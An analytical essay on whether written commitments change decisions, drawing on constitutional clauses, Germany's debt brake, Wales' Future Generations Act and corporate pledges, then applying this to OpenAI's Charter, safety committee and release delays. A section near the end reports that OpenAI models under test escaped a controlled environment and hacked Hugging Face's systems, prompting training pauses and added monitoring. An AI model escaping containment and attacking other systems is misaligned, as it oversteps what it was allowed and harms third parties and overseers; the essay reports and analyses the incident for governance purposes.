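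Germany's parliament suspended the constitutional limit on borrowing during the pandemic and authorised far more borrowing than the government turned out to need. The government then moved €60 billion of the unused borrowing authority into a fund for climate projects in later years. Members of parliament from the opposition Christian Democrats sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void. The judges held that the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending related to the pandemic, that emergency borrowing authority had to be used in the year of the emergency, and that parliament had changed the 2021 budget only after the year was over.

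The government immediately froze new spending commitments, ended its subsidy for buying electric cars within weeks, and had parliament retroactively declare an emergency for 2023. Arguments over how to fill the gap in the next budget contributed heavily to the coalition's collapse a year later. This is far stronger evidence that a constitutional text changed an investment decision than anything in the history of Article 20a.

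The difference arose partly because the debt limit contains a number, which left the government little room to argue about what the rule meant, whereas a government can dispute for years whether it is protecting the natural foundations of life well enough. The opposition also had its own lawyers, a right to bring the debt case and an obvious political motive to do so.

The rule was also strong enough to stop spending on climate projects, which are supposed to benefit future generations too, though its drafters may not have intended this. A precise rule protecting one interest of future generations can override a vaguer rule protecting another simply because it is easier to enforce.

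In March 2025 parliament amended the limit. Defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards it, and the government can borrow a further €500 billion for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The Christian Democrats, who had won the case in 2023 and had just campaigned on keeping the limit, led the change. The amendment needed two-thirds majorities, and parties opposed to it had won enough seats in February's election to block it in the new parliament. The old parliament therefore met again and passed it a week before the new one convened.

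A difficult amendment procedure had kept the text in place for sixteen years, but it did not prevent a change once the largest parties all wanted more money for defence. Because the amendment needed their votes, the Greens were able to secure €100 billion for the climate fund in return.

The limit's effect on Germany's debt is less clear. Debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, but employment was rising and interest rates were extremely low, which would have reduced the deficit under almost any rule.

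### Wales and the M4 relief road

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is an ordinary statute, but it specifies in more detail than most constitutions how a government should consider future generations. Public bodies must try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and reviews what they do, but cannot veto their decisions. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, because she regarded its duty as too general and aspirational for a court to enforce in that way.

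Belderbos presents the Act as a success, citing a 2022 review that found enthusiasm for it among businesses and the public sector. But the Commissioner carried out that review herself, and enthusiasm for the Act doesn't show that it changed any decisions.

The most famous decision associated with the Act was to cancel a relief road for the congested M4 motorway around Newport. Welsh governments had considered building the road for decades. By 2019 the plan was for 14 miles of new road, costing about £1.4 billion, across the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife. Sophie Howe, then the Commissioner, argued at the public inquiry that the road was incompatible with the Act. The inspector who ran the inquiry disagreed and recommended building it, but Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019.

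Drakeford gave two main reasons. His cabinet did not want to spend so much of its limited capital budget on one road, and he gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the Gwent Levels. He wrote that he would have refused the road on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The Welsh Government had also declared a climate emergency a few weeks before his decision.

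The Act was consistent with either approving the road or rejecting it, as Drakeford did. The inspector considered the Act and favoured the road. Drakeford's predecessor, Carwyn Jones, whose government had introduced the Act, later said that he would have built it. If Jones had stayed in office for another year, the motorway might well have been built with the Act in force, so the change of leader probably mattered more than the Act's text.

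The Act may have helped indirectly by creating an official whose job was to object and by giving Drakeford a respectable way to defend publicly a decision that angered many businesses. In 2023 the Welsh Government dropped or changed most of the other road schemes it had under review, which suggests a lasting change in policy. But the same party was in power throughout and was worried about emissions and money, so it's difficult to say how much of that change the Act caused.

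### Rights that somebody can organise around

Famous cases are a poor sample because people write about the clauses that produced a dramatic ruling and rarely about the dozens that nobody has used. *Empirical constitutional studies* similarly cautions against drawing causal conclusions from a few countries, and favours examining as many as possible.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested whether countries with any of six political rights in their constitutions protected those rights better in practice, using data from 186 countries. They found that this was the case for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to unionise and to form political parties. They found no such association for rights that people hold individually.

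Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that an organisational right creates its own defenders. A trade union has members, money and lawyers, and it will notice at once if the government tries to ban strikes or dissolve it, whereas someone whose individual right has been violated may be poor, frightened or in prison. They added in *Summary, Judgment* that dedicated organisations can sometimes make rights effective even without independent courts, because a government that wants to be seen as following the constitution finds it hard to ignore them. Linos called the argument "timely and provocative" in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of their later book.

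Posterity clauses are at a disadvantage because the people they protect cannot organise to defend them. Environmental associations can act on behalf of future generations, but courts do not always let them. In the German climate case, the judges dismissed the associations' own complaints for lack of standing, and the successful complainants were living individuals whom the associations supported. Germany's debt limit, by contrast, had a parliamentary opposition ready to defend it.

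The finding is still an association. Countries where unions are already powerful may be more likely to put union rights into their constitutions, and those unions could probably defend themselves without the text. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to reduce this problem, but no method can fully remove unmeasured differences.

### Does spending or pollution change?

Rights that require government spending are a closer parallel to AI developers' investment decisions. Chilton and Versteeg (2017), in *Rights without Resources*, used data on constitutional rights in 196 countries to test whether rights to education and health care lead governments to spend more on them. They found no statistically significant or practically meaningful increase.

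In a draft of the study, Chilton and Versteeg first estimated how likely each country was to adopt a given right, based on the other rights in its constitution. They then paired observations of countries with and without the right that were similar in that likelihood and in other characteristics, such as income, age structure and democracy. In the main estimates, a right to education was associated with extra education spending of 0.03% of GDP, and a right to health care with extra health spending of 0.02%. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error were small enough to make an increase of half a percent of GDP unlikely.

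These estimates hold the previous year's spending constant, so they could miss a small effect that built up over decades. But a simpler version without that control, which compared countries with their own past trends, also showed no significant increase. The result looks fairly solid for spending as a share of GDP, though a right may still have changed who received the money.

Environmental rights appear to do better in *Do Constitutions Matter?* (Jeffords and Minkler, 2014). Its main results cover 71 countries, which scored an average of about 54 on a 0 to 100 index of environmental performance. In a simple regression that controlled for income, the rule of law and population density, countries with a constitutional environmental right scored 2.7 points higher, or 1.4 points higher after adjusting for world region. Neither difference was statistically significant.

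Jeffords and Minkler worried that countries which already cared about the environment might be more likely to adopt environmental rights. They therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that make adoption more likely but do not otherwise affect the outcome. Their instruments were the number of other constitutions that already had environmental rights when a country wrote its own, the number of other economic and social rights in its constitution, and the age of the constitution or of the provision. With these instruments, the estimated effect rose to between 6.0 and 6.8 points and became statistically significant. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which would be surprisingly large for a short constitutional provision.

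There are reasons to doubt this result. The correction more than doubled the estimated effect, but it should have shrunk it if greener countries are more likely to adopt environmental rights, because the simple comparison would then exaggerate the effect. The increase could mean that countries with worse prospects tended to adopt the rights, that errors in the data had made the effect look smaller, or that the instruments are faulty. A country that promises its citizens work and social security may differ in many ways that matter for the environment, and Jeffords and Minkler conceded that newer countries have had less time to make environmental policy. Their instruments passed a standard test of validity, but such a test can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

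The effect was also concentrated in the index's measures of ecosystems, with no significant change in its measures of environmental effects on health, such as access to clean water. A later study by Jeffords found a positive relationship between environmental rights and a different measure, the Sustainable Development Index, according to Indiana University of Pennsylvania's *Economist Jeffords Publishes Article in Ecological Economics* (2021).

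The strength of a clause's wording may matter more than its subject. In *Does Constitutionalizing Economic and Social Rights Promote their Fulfillment?*, Kaletski, Minkler and colleagues (2014) separated provisions written as enforceable law from those written as directive principles. They measured outcomes with an index that compares each country with the best performers at the same income. Enforceable provisions were associated with a score 9.55 points (13%) higher on the health part of the index. The sample left out rich countries, and this result too is a correlation.

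Kaletski and colleagues also described a study of poverty by Minkler and Prakash, in which enforceable provisions reduced poverty and directive principles had no significant effect. This is the closest this literature comes to testing aspirational language against binding language. But these studies classify provisions by how strongly they are worded, which does not always match what courts will enforce. Courts in India and Brazil, for example, have read a great deal into general phrases.

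Other researchers are more pessimistic even about rights that courts can enforce. The economist Christian Bjørnskov and a co-author surveyed 188 constitutions and found social and economic rights in 75 and enforceable ones in 37. They also traced rights to health, education and social security over 50 years. In an openDemocracy article about the survey, the co-author argues that turning such goods into legal rights will not help the poor.

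### Countries that adopt a clause are different to begin with

Governments choose their constitutions, just as developers choose their commitments, so a right can look more effective than it is if the countries that adopt it already meant to respect it. A right can also look less effective than it is. Countries with constitutional rights to education and health care spend a smaller share of GDP on them than other countries do, probably because many of the constitutions with these rights are recent and belong to poorer states.

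The effect of posterity clauses is also hard to isolate. Verfassungsblog notes that they are especially common in Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many states wrote new constitutions after independence or the end of communism. Some wanted to signal their commitment to international norms, and foreign donors encouraged others. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. A government that adds a clause to please a lender may have little intention of following it. A country emerging from dictatorship is also changing its courts, economy and laws at the same time, so researchers cannot easily attribute any later improvement to the clause.

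None of these statistical studies isolates the effect of a posterity clause or tests preambles separately. Jeffords and Minkler come closest, since concern for future generations or sustainable development is one of seven features they counted in each environmental provision. They weighted the features equally, so a mention of posterity counted as much as a duty on the state. In their instrumental-variable estimates, each additional feature was associated with a score 2.3 to 2.5 points higher on the environmental index. The study did not account for the fact that about 20 of the 125 constitutions with environmental provisions contained statements that weakened their legal force.

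The case that a preamble's words alone change policy rests on theory and anecdote. A preamble might still influence how judges read other provisions, as Article 20a did in Germany. But Article 20a imposes a duty in the body of the constitution, and the young people who relied on it also had enforceable rights and a court with the power to strike down the law they challenged.

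## Do written pledges change lending and investment in other industries?

Corporate pledges are easier to test than constitutions. Many companies sign the same text on a known date while similar companies do not, and researchers can often look up what both groups later lent or emitted.

### Banks that promised net zero

In 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Each had 18 months to set 2030 targets for the sectors where it could make the most difference, and four years to have an outside body check those targets. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but it was unclear whether a bank that reported but missed its targets would face any penalty.

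*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses the European Central Bank's records of nearly all loans to euro-area companies from 2018 to 2023. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined the alliance. Most of these were very large, and the 34 had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the others.

The researchers measured how a bank's lending to the sectors it had targeted changed after it joined, relative to its other lending, and compared this with the change at non-members. Suppose that members' lending grows by 2% in targeted sectors and 5% in others, while non-members' lending grows by 3% and 6%. In both groups, lending to targeted sectors grows 3 points more slowly, so the estimated effect of joining is zero. In the strictest version, the researchers also compared how different banks treated the same company in the same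 year. This keeps them from mistaking a steelmaker's lower demand for loans, which reduces its borrowing from every bank, for an effect of joining.

On this strict comparison, joining had no statistically detectable effect on lending to targeted sectors. The estimate is an increase of about 1%, and the margin of error excludes a cut of more than 2.7%. Members didn't charge targeted companies noticeably higher interest either, and they became 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector. Some of those new borrowers may have been the cleaner companies in those sectors.

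Banks can also keep lending to polluters and press them to change. But companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to set a validated climate target, and among 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, emissions fell no faster at those whose main lender had joined than at the others. The evidence on renewable energy is less conclusive. Members' loans to renewable power projects did not increase significantly after the banks joined, but the margin of error doesn't rule out a rise of about 60%.

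In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that members reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without a commitment did the same. A member could therefore have published accurate figures showing that it kept its promise, even though the promise had not changed its lending.

The main weakness is that the data end about two years after most members joined, while the first targets were for 2030. Non-members may have felt the same public pressure, in which case the comparison would miss an effect that spread across the whole industry. Later data will not settle the matter, because the six largest US banks left the alliance in the weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and it closed in October 2025. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already told shareholders that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly".

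### Chemical companies before and after outside audits

A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies chose their own pollution goals and assessed their own progress. One of the programme's codes required the "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

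King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members. King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size making similar products.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. They suggested that membership can work as a "smoke screen", because careless and careful companies look much the same once they have adopted the same code. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the code.

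This result has limits too. The emissions figures come from the plants' own reports, and King and Lenox had to estimate plant size in most years. Their statistical models accounted for fixed differences between companies, but a company might join because it expects trouble that doesn't yet appear in the data.

From 2005, members had to obtain certification from outside auditors, which should have helped if self-assessment was the problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared participating plants with others in the industry, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would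 be hard to detect. But the auditors mainly checked whether companies had a proper management system, which a company can have even if its goals are very modest.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents the programme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction the programme caused.

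King remains fairly optimistic about self-regulation. He argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance. The US nuclear industry had both. Its safety institute inspected power plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which shut one plant down.

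### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019 nearly 200 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group. The statement contained no target or deadline. It named customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders as stakeholders and concluded, "We commit to deliver value to all of them" (24/7 Wall St., 2019).

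Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, read the corporate documents of more than a hundred public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Many had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but the updates generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most companies kept their commitment to putting shareholders first. Shareholders submitted over 40 proposals asking signatories how they would carry out the statement. Most of the companies replied that signing did not require the proposed changes, and none accepted that it did.

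This is good evidence about what the companies thought they had promised. It's weaker evidence about how they treated people, because a company can raise wages without amending its guidelines, and Bebchuk and Tallarita did not compare the signatories with companies that had not signed.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) compared signatories with other companies in the same industries. They found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, and found no sign that signatories had treated stakeholders better before or after signing. According to a summary by the research library Altiorem, signatories also had higher carbon emissions and relied more on government subsidies.

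The violations mostly reflect which companies signed rather than the effect of signing. A company with a bad record has more reason to want a better reputation, as the dirtier chemical companies did. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but they might have left even if they had not signed.

The Business Roundtable says that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way, and that they signed partly to describe what they already did and partly to challenge themselves to do more. To the extent that the statement described what they already did, it could not have changed much.

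### What happens to companies that miss their targets

Emissions targets are much more precise than the Roundtable's statement, and they have deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020. They found that 88 (9%) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) had disappeared, so at most 633 met theirs.

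In 2017 Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention this target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets. Media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly when the companies first announced those targets.

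Rajgopal has suggested that until pledges become enforceable, customers are the best hope of holding companies to them. He told Columbia Business School that the boycotts of Nike over child labour show how powerful customers can be. But customers can only punish failures they hear about. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research, reports that journalists mostly covered emissions targets when the companies disclosed the outcome.

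With only 88 failures, the researchers could have missed a small penalty, and investors and journalists were preoccupied with the pandemic in 2020. The results also don't show whether the targets reduced emissions. Many companies probably worked to meet them, but others may have chosen targets they expected to meet without trying.

### Coal policies that changed lending

The best evidence that a corporate pledge can work also comes from banks. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied 82 banks that had promised to restrict coal financing. They listed possible deals and scored each bank's policy from 0 to 1 by how many it banned. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out financing new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops, scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93. From 2020 it banned general financing for companies that earned more than half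 their revenue from coal used for fuel, a threshold due to fall to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030.

Banks with stronger policies cut their coal financing more. Green and Vallee found the same pattern when they compared different banks' dealings with the same coal company in the same year, so the reason cannot simply be that these companies wanted to borrow less.

To test whether coal companies just got their money elsewhere, Green and Vallee looked at which banks each of 486 companies had used from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. They measured a company's exposure as the average strength of those banks' later policies, weighted by how much business it had done with each bank. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed 20% less per year, and there was little sign that they found new lenders or sold more shares instead. Exposure had not predicted coal plant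 closures before 2015, but after that these companies' coal power plants were 41% more likely to close in a given year.

The 20% figure is less certain than it looks. Green and Vallee took the logarithm of one plus each company's borrowing to include years with no borrowing. Sastry and colleagues avoided this method because other researchers had shown that it can bias results and even reverse their sign. A simpler measure gives a smaller effect, with more exposed companies 5.6% less likely than usual to borrow at all in a given year. Five banks also account for 88% of the weight in the estimate, so it reflects the policies of a few large lenders more than the average coal policy. In the published version, Green and Vallee lowered their estimate of the emissions avoided from about one gigaton to 0.62 gigatons.

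The effect of a written policy is also hard to separate from the effect of the decision behind it. Banks with better environmental scores adopted stronger policies, and some might have stopped financing coal without publishing a policy. Green and Vallee think the policies may have come slightly after the banks began to cut back.

Even so, this result is much stronger than any for the net-zero alliance. The two studies are compatible, because a bank could stop financing coal while its total lending to mining, oil and gas stayed the same. The coal policies also differed from the alliance's targets in several ways that probably mattered. They banned particular deals, often within a year or two, and the campaign group Reclaim Finance tracked and scored them. A bank with a 2030 target could approve almost any loan today and plan to make up for it later.

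Coal companies also had few other places to borrow. The banks that adopted policies had supplied 60% of the industry's debt, and a company that needs a very large loan depends heavily on lenders that already know it. When a policy exempts some lenders, they can fill the gap left by the rest. In 2017 Brazil required its large banks to include social and environmental risks in their capital assessments. These banks cut lending to the sectors most exposed to those risks, but smaller, exempt banks lent them more.

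A specific ban does not always reduce lending or the activity it targets. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop coal mining and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut their loans.

### How closely AI developers resemble these companies

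Most AI developers write the terms of their own commitments, just as the chemical companies chose their own pollution goals. A safety framework that requires adequate safeguards without defining them is about as loose as a code that requires less waste without stating how much. An outside auditor could find full compliance with such a framework and still learn little about safety.

Competition probably makes promises harder to keep in AI than in banking. Coal made up only about 6% of large loans at the typical bank with a coal policy, so these banks could afford to stop lending to the industry. An AI developer that holds back its best model gives up its main product while its rivals sell theirs. Even a policy as precise as Barclays' might therefore have less effect at an AI company than it had at a bank.

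Monitoring of AI developers is also weaker. Researchers could study banks and chemical plants because regulators collect figures on loans and toxic emissions. No comparable public record shows how AI developers divide their computing power between safety and other work, so they could drop an internal target even more quietly than Finnair did.

But only a few companies build the most advanced models. If one of them holds back, customers can easily switch, but if all of them adopted the same restriction, customers would have fewer alternatives than coal companies did. With so few companies, researchers also can't average over hundreds of signatories and non-signatories, so they must rely much more on the details of individual decisions.

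AI also changes faster. The net-zero banks had about nine years to meet their first targets, whereas an AI developer may have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing a new model within months. After so short a time, outsiders are more likely to remember the promise, and the executives who made it are probably still in charge. But the promise also goes out of date sooner, so the company can more plausibly argue for revising it.

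None of these studies examined what employees did when their company broke a promise. A loan officer who disliked a bank's climate record could do little about it, whereas leading AI researchers can threaten to join a rival. That threat probably protects the safety budget less than it protects other commitments, because most of these researchers never see the budget.

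## Has OpenAI's Charter delayed a release?

OpenAI has kept its Charter on its website since 2018. The Charter's legal status changed in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to use its principles in carrying out the company's mission. If outside enforcement affects release decisions, OpenAI should have become more willing to hold models back since then.

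OpenAI did hold back more in 2026, when it paused training twice, slowed work on one model and shelved another. But all of this followed a serious security incident, and the written rule that OpenAI cited was its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities would stop it from releasing or developing a model. The case that the Charter itself caused a delay is stronger for two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-4.

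### Two early delays

Besides the promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI, the Charter has principles on sharing AI's benefits widely, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Not all of these principles favour caution. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. People at OpenAI can therefore quote the Charter to support either releasing a model early or waiting.

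The Charter says OpenAI expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted this line in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. No other release decision is so directly linked to the Charter. But OpenAI's leaders might have withheld GPT-2 without it, since they had published the Charter less than a year earlier, presumably with the same worries in mind. Altman later explained that they were nervous about the effects on society, which could be true whether or not the Charter influenced the decision.

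OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and made available in March 2023. In a document published with the model, the company wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. The Charter gives a very similar fear as the reason for the promise to stop and assist. But much of the work also made GPT-4 a better product, and during those eight months OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much to start the race.

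### Launches that skipped the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that an OpenAI director learned of the missing approval from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman did not mention it. Because Microsoft ran the test, the episode is mainly evidence about what OpenAI's directors knew.

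OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, his lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side and assumed in his answer that Molo would prove the facts, so his testimony does not establish them.

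Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board since August 2024, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined after these launches, so he could not describe them from experience as a board member.

Even if Molo was right about GPT-4 Turbo, it is hard to say which part of the Charter OpenAI broke. The Charter does not mention a safety board or require a review before a release. A director who objected could have cited its general commitment to safety, but would have needed some other power to act on the objection.

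### The board dismisses Altman and loses

The nonprofit's directors did have one such power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. They used it on 17 November 2023, eleven days after the launch of GPT-4 Turbo.

The directors who dismissed Altman complained mostly about his honesty. Natasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and was also worried about his resistance to oversight. Altman described what happened as a breakdown of trust and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Neither presented it as a dispute over whether to release a particular model.

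More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. He returned within five days, and McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, left the board. Many of the employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, which the dismissal had put in doubt. Staff can hold a company to its promises by threatening to leave, as Anthropic's Amodei has argued, but OpenAI's staff used that threat to overrule the directors, whose job was to protect the mission.

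As far as anyone knows, the crisis did not delay any model. It did postpone OpenAI's online store for customised versions of ChatGPT from November to January, but only because staff were busy.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. That year, OpenAI dissolved her team and the group that studied how to keep very capable AI under human control. So the one serious attempt to use the nonprofit's authority against the company's management seems to have weakened that authority.

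### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI has never publicly acted on its promise to stop competing with a rival AGI project and assist it instead, and it is unclear whether it has ever had to. The promise applies only if the rival's project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI decides whether it is. The promise does not apply if OpenAI expects to build AGI first.

That may well be what the company expects. Not For Private Gain (2026), in an audit of OpenAI's first months under the restructuring agreements, noted that Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to build something he would call AGI, at least for internal use, by the end of the year. But if OpenAI thinks AGI is months away and has at least one rival of about the same strength, one might expect it to have worked out what stopping and assisting would involve. The critics asked OpenAI whether it was still committed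 to the promise and what it had done to prepare, and found that it had given little public indication of either.

Altman's April 2026 principles omit the promise, but OpenAI still publishes the Charter, and only the Charter appears in its agreements with the states. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" the office had obtained. But Not For Private Gain argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI also wrote it into the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done.

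### What the verdict in Musk v. Altman decided

Musk's lawsuit could have tested OpenAI's early commitments in court, but it failed because he sued too late. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that the legal time limits of two to three years had run out before he sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

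The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk's complaint was mostly about money and control. His lawyers argued that the founders had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman replied that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. The jury did not have to decide whether the Charter should have delayed a particular model.

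### What the restructuring agreements added

Under the October 2025 agreements, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

Before the agreements, in September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of Altman and let it stop releases, according to a report from that month, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The agreements give the committee powers "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI apparently set out that practice in a document it has not published. The states therefore largely preserved an arrangement that OpenAI had already chosen.

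Under the terms they added, OpenAI can no longer abolish the committee at will. Senior executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year, so the states can ask questions. In principle, the states could go to court if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

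The committee is weaker than it looks for several reasons. Its members are part-time directors, and all but the chair, Kolter, also sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain thought might bias decisions towards speed. In its 2026 audit, the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired people to give away money.

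The agreements require only that the nonprofit get the staff and resources it reasonably needs. A more specific term has worked better. It gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and in September OpenAI chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, suggests that this was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The uproar may explain why OpenAI chose Christiano, but the agreements required it to appoint someone by the deadline.

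### Two delays without dates

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said he had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence that a written power has held up releases at OpenAI, but it would be much more useful with dates. The requests might reflect the states' new powers if both came after October 2025, but if both came before, the committee was already working without those powers. Kolter's published testimony does not settle the timing, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

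The requests probably came between September 2024, when the committee became independent, and the day Kolter testified. About two-thirds of that period came before the agreements. If each request was equally likely to fall on any day, there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one came before the agreements, though the chance would be lower if OpenAI released more models in the later months. One of those earlier requests may have concerned a model that OpenAI planned to release in the summer of 2025 for anyone to download and run. Altman postponed it that July for more safety tests, and it came out in August.

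It would also help to know how long the delays lasted. Executives might accept a request without complaint because they respect the committee, or because it delays a release by only three days. Kolter was testifying for OpenAI, which was trying to show that it took safety seriously, so he had no reason to emphasize that a delay was short. But he gave a specific number under oath, which he could not have done truthfully if the committee had never used its power. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the details in the annual report on its mission that the agreements require.

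### The July incident and the first training pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after fixing a related server problem. It realised that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it and reported it to law enforcement. Staff may not have understood in June how serious the problem was. But OpenAI's decisions changed completely after the disclosure, while the Charter, the restructuring agreements and the Preparedness Framework stayed in force with the same wording.

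After the incident, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models that the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

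OpenAI's reasons were the incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. In a separate post, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

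Not everyone believed OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described commenters who asked how anyone outside the company could check that the new safeguards worked. Some suspected the pause was marketing, and others wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a pause made for safety from one made for either of those reasons.

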